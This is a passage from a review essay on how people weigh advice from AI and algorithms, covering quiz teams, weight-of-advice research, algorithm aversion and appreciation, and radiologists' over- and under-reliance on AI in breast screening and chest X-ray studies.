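Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. That may be too harsh, because sticking with an answer that one AI supported was a good policy. Their counts imply at least 183 cases in which the team was right and only one AI agreed. A team that always kept such an answer would have been right about six times for every time it missed the other AI's correct answer. The teams did better than that. They changed their minds in 11 of the 31 cases where they should have, and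 they abandoned a right answer that had an AI's support in only about three of 604 cases.

The 1.7 per cent rate for misled teams is low partly because at least one AI agreed with the team in 604 of the 666 cases. Relative self-reliance is better judged from the 62 cases where neither did. Teams kept their own answer in 54 of those, which gives about 0.87. The eight teams that abandoned their answer seem to have faced two AIs that disagreed with each other as well as with the team. Gor and colleagues' table shows no misled teams where the two AIs gave the same answer, so it doesn't quite support their statement that teams are misled more than 10 per cent of the time when the AIs agree on a wrong answer.

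The 3.9 per cent rate has a similar explanation. Teams started out wrong in 998 cases. In 820 of them, they were unsure or had no answer, so they had little to defend, and they missed only 1.1 per cent of those chances. They missed 16.9 per cent when they were confident.

The teams did so well overall partly because they could tell fairly well when they needed help, without having to judge the AI's answer. They were right 78 per cent of the time when they were confident, and only 4 per cent when they were unsure. The emergency doctor who suspects an infection may not have such a clear sense of when she is wrong.

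When teams did have to judge the AIs, they most often relied on whether the two agreed. In 55 per cent of the revised answers where teams had a real choice and at least one option was right, they chose an answer that both AIs had given, and it was always correct. However, these figures leave out the questions that everyone got wrong, including any on which the AIs agreed, and two systems built on the same language model may well share its mistakes. Where the AIs disagreed, teams relied mainly on their own knowledge and were right about 91 per cent of the time, whereas choosing by the AIs' stated confidence worked little better than a coin toss.

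Practice seems to have helped. When the AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27 per cent of the time at the start and 75 per cent by the end. But quiz players soon find out whether an answer was right, while a doctor may not know for days, if ever.

### Advice about numbers

People often need to estimate a number, such as a price or a patient's risk of cancer, and they can then move part of the way towards the advice. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

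weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, give the example of a person who starts at 150, receives advice of 163 and settles on 155. The person has moved 5 of the 13 units towards the advice, so its weight is 5/13, or 0.38. A weight of 0 means that the person kept the first estimate, 1 means that they adopted the advice, and 0.5 means that they split the difference. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in their appendix, which would mean dividing by zero whenever someone ignored the advice.)

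*Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, in which the average weight given to advice was 0.39. That is usually too low. The average of two equally accurate people's estimates tends to beat either one, because their errors partly cancel out. But most of the experiments in the meta-analysis offered participants little or no money. Løhre and Halkjelsvik studied a Norwegian television show whose contestants could win up to 100,000 kroner, about $10,000, by estimating things like how far a cow walks in a day. The advice came from relatives, celebrities or viewers in the contestant's home town. Contestants gave it an average weight of 0.58, yet their estimates hardly improved.

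The weight of advice doesn't measure whether the advice helped, because the formula doesn't include the right answer. A person who moves from 150 to 155 gets closer to the right answer if it is 170 and further from it if it is 140, but the weight is 0.38 in both cases.

Averages are also easy to misread. Løhre and Halkjelsvik explain that weights often cluster around 0, 0.5 and 1. An average of 0.39 therefore does not necessarily mean that people typically move about two-fifths of the way towards advice. A person who ignored six pieces of advice and adopted four would average 0.40 without ever compromising. For this reason, Himmelstein and Budescu model advice-taking in two stages, in which people first choose whether to decline, adopt or compromise, and those who compromise then decide how far to move.

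The formula is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the person who first guessed 150 receives advice of 151 and then settles on 155 for some other reason, the weight is 5. If the advice is also 150, the weight is undefined, although the agreement may matter a lot to the person. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* raises the related possibility that people use advice even when they give it zero weight. They might, for example, become surer of an estimate they don't change.

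With two advisers, even a weight of 0.5 on their average estimate can be too low. If a person and two AIs are equally accurate and make independent errors, each estimate should get a third of the weight, so the average of the two AIs should get about 0.67. If the AIs tend to make the same errors, the second adds less information and the right weight is lower.

### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

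Asking people how much they trust a tool is much easier than running an advice-taking experiment, and their answers partly reflect their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI also followed its recommendations more often, with a correlation of 0.425. But self-reports accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in how often people followed the AI. Reported reliance also tended to be lower among people who used the underlying evidence in their decisions and higher among those who used the AI's explanations.

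The gap exists partly because a questionnaire typically asks for an overall opinion, whereas people decide case by case. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also cites research finding that people sometimes accept advice despite reservations about the system. A quiz team that muted an AI but kept using its answers to bonus questions distrusted its timing and valued its knowledge, and a single trust score couldn't have captured both.

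Correcting people's trust doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants managed uncrewed vehicles by agreeing or disagreeing with automated advice. When their trust was too high or too low, some received a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. They used the advice no more accurately than participants who got no messages.

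Researchers can also observe trust through choices that carry a risk. The quiz teams had to choose their AIs before each round or game, and a bad choice could lose them points. At the in-person tournament, the teams' preferences correlated strongly (0.76) with the points the AIs earned. The correlation at the online tournament was 0.57, which could be due to chance because each tournament had only eight AIs. These choices show only which AI a team preferred, not whether the team would notice that AI's mistakes.

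### Whether people and AI do better together

The quiz teams did better than either the players or the AIs alone. This is unusual, because people often can't tell an AI's correct recommendations from its wrong ones (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025).

The best-known evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, nearly all of them before chatbots based on language models became common. Differences were measured with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations so that studies with different scoring systems can be compared. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23). The person in the worked example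 fits this pattern, scoring 78 per cent with the AI, compared with 70 for the person alone and 80 for the AI alone.

The results varied a great deal and depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 69. In identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 90. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

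That is plausible, but arithmetic alone could produce some of the pattern. The stronger the AI is compared with the person, the fewer chances the person has to correct it and the more chances to overrule it wrongly. Suppose that in the worked example the AI alone had been right in 55 cases and the person alone in 5. With the same relative reliance of 0.55 and 0.70, the person would wrongly overrule the AI about 25 times and rightly overrule it three or four times. The person would then finish about 21 correct answers behind the AI instead of four, despite being no worse at judging its advice.

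The type of task also mattered. Combinations did worse than the better partner at choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27), but possibly better at creating something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19, which could be due to chance). In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the job in advance. The analysis therefore mostly covers people reviewing an AI's answers and provides much less evidence about other ways of sharing work.

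The shortfall against the better partner does not seem to have faded. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues had found no overall gain or loss compared with the better partner among studies from 2022 and 2023, which suggested that the problem might have been fading. In October 2026 the same team published a new analysis limited to generative AI, which produces text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find the studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35).

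The second figure rests on only 171 results from 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. Without that test, a study can show that a tool helps people but not whether they should have let it decide. Combinations did better where people and AI divided the work, though the team warns that other differences between the experiments might explain this. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of its results come from models that are now outdated.

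The quiz teams are an exception to the pattern, since the AIs were better than the players alone, but the teams they advised still did better than the AIs. This was probably due in large part to the questions. Gor and colleagues had asked writers for questions that would exploit the known weaknesses of both people and AI, so each could often supply what the other lacked. On 11 per cent of the bonus questions, the players' accuracy was more than 20 percentage points higher than the AIs'. Today's models would probably get many of those questions right, leaving the players fewer chances to improve on the AIs' answers.

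## People who turn down an algorithm that outperforms them: forecasts, jokes and skin cancer

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people advised by a more accurate AI tend to do worse than the AI alone. One possible cause is algorithm aversion, in which people reject an algorithm's advice even though they would accept the same advice from a person, or it is better than a person's. The algorithm can be an AI or just a formula that combines, for example, a student's grades and test scores. Such formulas tend to forecast well. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a meta-analysis of 136 studies on predicting human health and behaviour in which algorithms outperformed people by 10 per cent on average.

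### Forecasters who watch the model make mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five experiments to find out why people still prefer human forecasters. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as admissions officers for a business school. They read facts about real past students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each student's percentile in a ranking that combined grades, classmates' respect and later career. A statistical model also predicted the percentiles from the same facts.

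The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned after each one how far off it was. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned how far off those were. A third group saw both, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to use their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, and earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

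The model's forecasts were worth $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own. But people who had seen the model perform were much less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform them. The published test statistics imply that seeing both sets of forecasts cut the share of people who chose the model by roughly 40 percentage points. People who saw only their own mistakes did not become significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts.

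The researchers conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. But some of that confidence was unrealistic to begin with. In another experiment, 1,036 people online ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. Those without practice expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only six. Those who had watched it expected about 15, which was more accurate. Their mistake was to prefer their own forecasts, which were exactly right for only about two states.

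Across the five experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster chose the human, so the model had to seem clearly better before they would use it. Participants also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That could be a reason to forgive a person's early errors, but it was a poor one in the admissions task, because participants got no feedback during the ten paid forecasts and so had little chance to improve.

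The size of the model's lead may have mattered too. In the airline task, people's forecasts were off by about eight places and the model's by about four. Seeing both reduced the share who chose the model by only about 15 percentage points, again based on the test statistics. The airline experiment also differed in other ways, such as having a single paid forecast, so the larger lead may not fully explain the result.

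### Letting people adjust the forecast

In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers again let participants choose between their own forecasts and an imperfect algorithm's. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. This held even when they could make only very limited changes.

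Small adjustments to a model's forecasts can do only limited harm. In the first admissions experiment, the model's paid forecasts were off by 22.1 percentiles on average and the participants' own by 26.6. If participants could move each of the model's forecasts by up to four percentiles, the average error would be at most 26.1, still slightly lower than their own, even if every change went the wrong way. So if staff would otherwise ignore a good model, an organisation could let them adjust it a little and still get more accurate forecasts than they would make on their own.

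Letting people adjust the advice works less well when there are only two options. An emergency doctor whose tool recommends treating for a clot can only treat or not treat, so permission to modify the advice is permission to reject it. The option to adjust also doesn't show people when the algorithm is wrong. Using the algorithm more was better in these experiments because it outperformed the participants, but people might welcome the chance to adjust a bad algorithm just as much.

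Companies, like the participants, seem to turn down algorithms that outperform them. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. The firms that used them made fewer errors, but this may be because well-run firms are more likely both to use algorithms and to forecast well.

### Jokes recommended by friends

Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Making sense of recommendations*, asked people to predict what someone else would find funny, a task that should favour people. In one experiment, described by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in a Valley News column (2016), the researchers recruited 61 pairs of visitors at a Chicago museum, mostly friends or relatives. Each person rated 12 jokes, saw their partner's ratings of four of them, and predicted the partner's ratings of the other eight. An algorithm predicted those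 eight ratings more accurately, using the same four ratings and patterns in the ratings of 454 people.

Another experiment involved 75 pairs of people, most of whom had known each other for more than five years. *It's No Joke* (Gerdeman, 2020) reports that the algorithm picked the jokes people found funniest 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for humans.

People were still reluctant to rely on the algorithm. Yeomans and colleagues attribute this partly to a belief that the way people recommend jokes is easier to understand. You can easily imagine a friend choosing a joke by remembering what has made you laugh before. But the friend can't say exactly how those memories lead to a prediction, and the algorithm also starts from what you have laughed at.

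Preferring the friend does little harm here, because accuracy of 57 per cent rather than 61 means about four more bad picks in every 100. A joke may also be funnier because a friend chose it, in which case turning down the algorithm isn't a mistake. A wrong diagnosis is more serious than a bad joke, and the patient mostly needs the diagnosis to be right, whoever makes it.

### How well patients understand a dermatologist

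Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, tested whether people really understand human experts better than algorithms. According to Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020), participants read that either a dermatologist or an algorithm would examine scans of their skin for cancer, and rated how well they understood the process. They then explained the process in writing and rated their understanding again.

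The technique exposes the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works, such as a zip, until they try to explain it. In an early version of the study, participants' average rating of their own understanding fell from 5.08 to 4.52 on a seven-point scale for the dermatologist, but only from 3.99 to 3.83 for the algorithm, a drop that could be due to chance. They had overestimated how well they understood the doctor, but already knew they didn't understand the algorithm.

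The illusion accounts for only part of the difference, however. Participants rated their understanding of the dermatologist 1.09 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm before the explanations, and 0.69 points higher afterwards. They may have understood more about doctors, or a single attempt at explaining may not have removed the whole illusion. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one thing can expose people's poor understanding of something unrelated, so the drop may reflect some general humility as well as a discovery about dermatologists in particular.

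Cadario and colleagues also tested a remedy by showing some participants a diagram of how a doctor or an algorithm judges a mole, for example by its asymmetry, border, colour and diameter. In one experiment, people without the diagram were more willing to use the doctor than the algorithm, by 0.57 points on a seven-point scale. With the diagram, the difference was 0.01. In a second experiment, the difference was 1.08 points without the diagram and 0.58 with it. Participants who saw the diagram felt they understood the doctor and the algorithm almost equally well, so a lack of understanding did not explain all of their reluctance to use the algorithm.

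The researchers then placed Google ads for a real skin-cancer app. Adding that the algorithm compares the shape, size and colour of moles nearly doubled the share of people who clicked, from 3.3 to 6.4 per cent. The added words give no information about how often the app is right. The maker of a useless app could run the same ad, and the extra clicks would be unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense.

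### What a patient gains by being able to question a doctor

These experiments suggest that distrust of opaque software often rests on the mistaken belief that human judgement is more transparent. A dermatologist who has seen thousands of moles may recognise a melanoma at a glance without being able to say which earlier cases led to that judgement. A patient who accepts this diagnosis but rejects an algorithm's because nobody can see how it works is treating the two differently for a reason that applies to both.

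People may prefer a doctor because they can question a doctor and hold them responsible. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Dermatology* (2020) argues that a dermatologist can explain a conclusion from clinical evidence, but that AI's decisions could not be explained this way. Cadario's team acknowledges in Harvard Business Review's *For Patients to Trust Medical AI, They Need to Understand It* that patients also feel unable to hold AI accountable for mistakes as they could a person.

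Questioning a dermatologist is useful when someone can check the answer. If the dermatologist points to an irregular border, a second doctor can look at it, and it hardly matters whether the border first prompted the diagnosis. The patient can also mention that the mole has grown since spring, and the dermatologist can reconsider. Software that gives only a risk score from a photograph provides no reason to check and no way to add information. Other software could highlight the border and prompt the patient to report changes, so the objection applies only to some tools.

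Responsibility is a weaker reason to prefer the doctor's judgement. It gives doctors a motive to be careful and injured patients someone to sue, but it doesn't help anyone identify which diagnoses are wrong. Suppose dermatologists miss ten melanomas in every 100 and an algorithm misses five. A patient who chooses the dermatologist for the sake of accountability doubles the risk of a missed melanoma. Some patients may accept the higher risk, but they should at least know about it.

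With decision support, the doctor sees the algorithm's advice and remains responsible for the decision. Patients seem to like this arrangement. In the survey *Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnostics* (2020), a large majority supported the use of AI in medicine, but most thought it could not and should not replace the dermatologist.

Responsibility can also make doctors rely too little on algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person. Doctors who expect to be blamed for following a bad algorithm, but not for ignoring a good one, have a personal reason to ignore algorithms.

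The reply doesn't explain the other experiments either. Legal liability isn't a concern when a friend recommends a bad joke. The admissions forecasters who chose their own forecasts over the model's had no one else to hold responsible, and their choice only lowered their expected bonus.

### People who prefer advice from an algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people relied more on identical advice when it seemed to come from an algorithm than when it seemed to come from other people. Many researchers had by then taken algorithm aversion for granted. In the first experiment, 202 participants guessed the weight of a 164-pound man from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds, and could revise their guess. On average, they moved 45% of the way toward the advice when it seemed to come from an algorithm and 30% when it seemed to come from people.

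Participants also gave the algorithm's advice more weight than human advice when they forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted how attractive a stranger would find a potential date (0.38 against 0.26). The researchers asked 119 academics to predict the results of the dating experiment. On average, the academics expected people to give human advice more weight.

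But participants who prefer an algorithm to a person (algorithm appreciation) may still use it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, the algorithm combined the guesses of 314 earlier participants, while the human advice came from one of them, chosen at random. The ideal weights were about 1 for the algorithm's advice and 0.5 for the person's, but participants gave them 0.34 and 0.24. They favoured the algorithm but underweighted its advice by much more than the person's.

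### Why the results differ

Logg and colleagues reused the airline task, so their results can be compared fairly directly with those of Dietvorst and colleagues. The table shows how often people based their bonus on the algorithm.

| Experiment | Alternative to the algorithm | Had people seen its errors? | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logg and colleagues | Another participant | No | 88% |
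| Logg and colleagues | Themselves | No | 66% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Themselves | No | 63% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Themselves | Yes | 55% |

The last two figures cover only participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect forecasts, so the shares among all participants were probably lower. Even so, the two teams' results are consistent. Most people are willing to use an algorithm before they have seen it make mistakes, and less willing afterwards. They are also much more willing to use it in place of a stranger's judgement than in place of their own. The second difference was larger in this task, at 22 points compared with eight, so some of what looks like distrust of algorithms is probably people's overconfidence in their own judgement.

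Whether people prefer the algorithm also depends on who the human adviser is. The advisers in Logg and colleagues' experiments were mostly ordinary participants, and it is reasonable to expect an algorithm to guess a man's weight better than a random stranger would. The preference can reverse when the alternative is an expert. In a study they cite, people imagining themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation for an operation more often than a computer's. Logg and colleagues point out that this is hard to call a mistake without knowing which adviser was better.

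A common explanation is that people want algorithms for facts and humans for matters of taste. *Recommendation as Generalization*, a paper on online recommendations, cites earlier work by Logg in which people preferred human experts for subjective decisions. But people in the dating experiment gave more weight to the algorithm when predicting attraction, which is about as subjective as a task can be. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* suggests that people may be more open to algorithms when they decide for someone else. Participants in the dating experiment were matchmakers for strangers, while a person who wants a joke is choosing for themselves. No experiment described here varied only who the decision was for, so this explanation remains a guess.

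Expertise seems to make people rely less on advice from both algorithms and other people. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 professionals in US national security, who made forecasts more often at work. The public gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to people's, but the professionals largely ignored both. With the algorithm's advice, the public's forecasts were more accurate than the professionals'.

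The apparent harm to these experts from ignoring good advice rests on only three forecasts, and the advice was poor on one of them. It gave a 12 per cent chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016, and one did so on 29 December. The researchers used the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one. The advice averaged 0.68 over the three events, worse than the 0.50 that answering "50 per cent" every time would have scored. The result shows that these professionals resisted advice, as radiologists often do, but it can't show that resisting was generally unwise.

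### Whether people distrust chatbots

The algorithms in these experiments mostly supplied a number. Current chatbots write fluent explanations and answer questions, which removes some of the reasons people gave for preferring humans and makes the chatbots' advice harder to distinguish from a person's. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* describes experiments in which participants could not effectively tell an AI's medical answers from doctors'.

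People still rate AI's work lower when they know AI is the source. In *Evaluating Human Perception and Bias in AI-Generated Humor*, Joshi (2025) had 174 people judge jokes written by AI and by humans. They rated the two about equally, and rated the AI's jokes higher when they didn't know who had written them. The study tested writing jokes rather than choosing them, but it suggests that some prejudice against AI has persisted even as its work has improved.

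In *Patients’ Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine* (2026), a European survey of patients' views on life-threatening heart disease, participants rejected letting algorithms decide whether to implant a heart device. They objected less to models they saw as personalised risk prediction than to ones they saw as AI, so part of their objection may be to the term "AI".

People can also trust a chatbot's advice too much. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that in a 2026 study of skin diagnosis, non-experts tended to accept a language model's advice even when it was wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the model's explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13 per cent when it was right and reduced it by about 21 per cent when it was wrong.

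The earlier experiments help explain this. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants turned against the model after seeing its errors scored one by one, but a person who asks a chatbot about a mole may never learn whether the answer was right. That person is more like Logg and colleagues' participants, who had seen no errors and tended to follow the advice. Physicians in the skin study could recognise many of the model's mistakes themselves, and their accuracy stayed about the same when its advice was bad.

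## Radiologists reading scans with AI

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, warns radiologists against both automation bias (relying too much on software) and algorithm aversion (relying on it too little). Experiments have found radiologists making both errors. Yet in a large Swedish trial, breast screening with AI found more cancers than screening without it, even though nobody could follow the software's computation.

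### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system, but no such system existed and the researchers controlled the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

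| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists also chose a different category about a fifth of the time when the suggestion was right. If the percentages in the table hold for the 40 mammograms with mixed advice, inexperienced radiologists rated about 62 per cent of those correctly and very experienced ones about 71 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for someone who copied every suggestion.

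Nobody rated the same mammograms without a suggestion, so the radiologists might have made some of these mistakes anyway. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas and scores each from 0 to 100. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and then again with the tool six weeks later. The tool had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. The typical reader caught 71 per cent of those cancers alone (ten of the 14) but only 39 per cent with the tool (five or six). Eye-tracking showed that readers also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often with the tool.

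The tool's false alarms had the opposite effect. With the tool, readers cleared 39 per cent of 14 normal mammograms it had wrongly marked, compared with 21 per cent without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these mammograms, on which six of the ten readers marked a false alarm when reading alone and two did with the tool. The tool's highest score on that image was 35, which may have been low enough to reassure them. Alternatively, readers may have been less willing to recall women for further tests when they had the tool, which would explain both the missed cancers and the fewer false alarms.

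A reader can also inspect a false mark and dismiss it, but has no sign of where to look for a missed cancer. Dismissing a mark seems to take experience, though. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), radiologists looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. When the AI raised false alarms, inexperienced readers rated only 23 per cent of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63 per cent without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable with or without AI. The study had only three readers at each level, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

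A common recommendation is for radiologists to read the image before they see the AI's advice, but an experiment led by Pesapane gives this little support. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane calls reading first the easiest available protection against anchoring on someone else's answer. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers in the experiment secretly moved 30 per cent of an AI's ratings of 200 mammograms by one category. The altered ratings swayed six radiologists in 36 per cent of cases when they saw the ratings first, and in 34 per cent when they had already made their own assessment. Reading first does at least leave a record of the radiologist's own assessment, which a hospital needs to measure reliance on the AI.

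AI can influence radiologists' decisions even when they rate a scan correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested trainee radiologists with wrong risk estimates. In 19.4 per cent of the cases they put in the right BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to fit the wrong estimate. Dratsch and colleagues' experiment scored only the category, so it would have missed this effect.

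All these experiments contained far more AI errors than a working clinic would see. In Taib and colleagues' test, the tool was wrong on 28 of 60 cases. Results can be favourable when the mix of right and wrong AI answers is more typical. RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* describes a 2025 study in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI, the radiologists detected cancer more accurately and spent more time looking at areas that contained lesions.

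### Correct warnings that radiologists discount

Radiologists in a Swedish screening programme seem to have trusted AI too little. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and an AI tool each examined mammograms from nearly 55,000 women. If any of them flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results in the table, except for the last column, which is calculated from the two before it.

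| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, but not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |

The radiologists recalled women three times as often when one colleague had flagged the scan as when only the AI had, but found half as many cancers per 1,000 flags from a colleague. The 22 per cent figure somewhat overstates the AI's accuracy, because the radiologists presumably recalled only the most convincing of its flags, and the dismissed ones may have included few cancers. The researchers point out that the AI may have flagged signs that are less obvious to a radiologist, so the low recall rate need not reflect distrust. If so, opacity is part of the problem, since a colleague can explain what looked suspicious and the AI can't.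 Following up the women who were not recalled should show how many cancers the radiologists missed.

### Why AI predictions did not help with chest X-rays

Radiologists may discount good AI advice and follow bad advice because they combine it incorrectly with what they already know. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asking 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone and others with an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The paper first appeared in 2023 and the AI was a research model from 2019, so the results are better evidence about radiologists than about current software.

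The researchers judged accuracy by the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test. This meant that if the AI noticed something the specialists had missed, it counted as an error. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions still did not make radiologists more accurate on average, while seeing the patient's clinical history reduced their average error by 4 per cent. History can change what an image means. For example, a cloudy area in the lung probably indicates pneumonia if the patient has had a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely without one.

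The radiologists used the AI, since their estimates moved about 18 per cent closer to its predictions. They did better when its predictions were confidently negative and worse when they were uncertain. These effects cancelled out, leaving no overall improvement. In an end-of-study survey, only 16 per cent thought the AI was inaccurate, so low opinions of the tool don't explain the lack of improvement.

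To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' estimates with the best possible combination of the two sources. The calculation uses odds, so that a probability of 20 per cent becomes odds of 1 to 4. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. The model is:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

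An ideal reader gives full weight to their own assessment (d = 1) and to the AI's evidence (b = 1), counting only what the AI adds to their own reading. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.88 for d and 0.26 for b, so they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20 per cent and the AI provides new evidence that multiplies the odds by four. The probability should rise to 50 per cent, but a reader with these weights would reach only about 30 per cent.

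The AI sometimes made radiologists less accurate because they treated its evidence as independent of their own, when both came from the same X-ray. Giving good evidence too little weight can't explain this, because a radiologist who adjusts an estimate in the right direction, but not far enough, still ends up closer to the truth than one who doesn't adjust it.

Suppose one patient in ten has a condition, and the AI gives a particular patient a 30 per cent chance of having it. Someone who hasn't seen the X-ray should be more worried after seeing that score. But a radiologist who has already noticed a faint shadow and allowed for it learns nothing from the score if the AI is responding to the same shadow. If shadows that really indicate disease usually score higher, 30 per cent is a reason to worry less. When the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 per cent, radiologists tended to raise their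 estimates where the ideal reader would have lowered them.

The same radiologist can therefore rely too little on a confident AI and too much on an uncertain one. This explanation fits the data much better than the alternatives Agarwal and colleagues tried, although they did not preregister this part of the analysis. Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, which is evidence against another explanation the researchers considered, that radiologists only raise their estimates, perhaps for fear of being sued over a missed disease.

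Better training might correct both mistakes, but the gain would be limited here. The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, and even a perfect combination of the AI and a radiologist's reading would have raised that to 86 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless the mistakes can be corrected, it is better to give most cases either to the AI or to a radiologist without AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI advice.

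### The Swedish screening trial

Swedish screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to screening with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists decided whom to recall. They could see the score, and for examinations that scored 8 or more the software also marked suspicious areas.

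| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. They were 12 per cent less common with AI, but this could easily be due to chance, since the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. This range met the trial's main aim of ruling out an increase of 20 per cent or more. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates the evidence by attributing the 12 per cent difference to AI.

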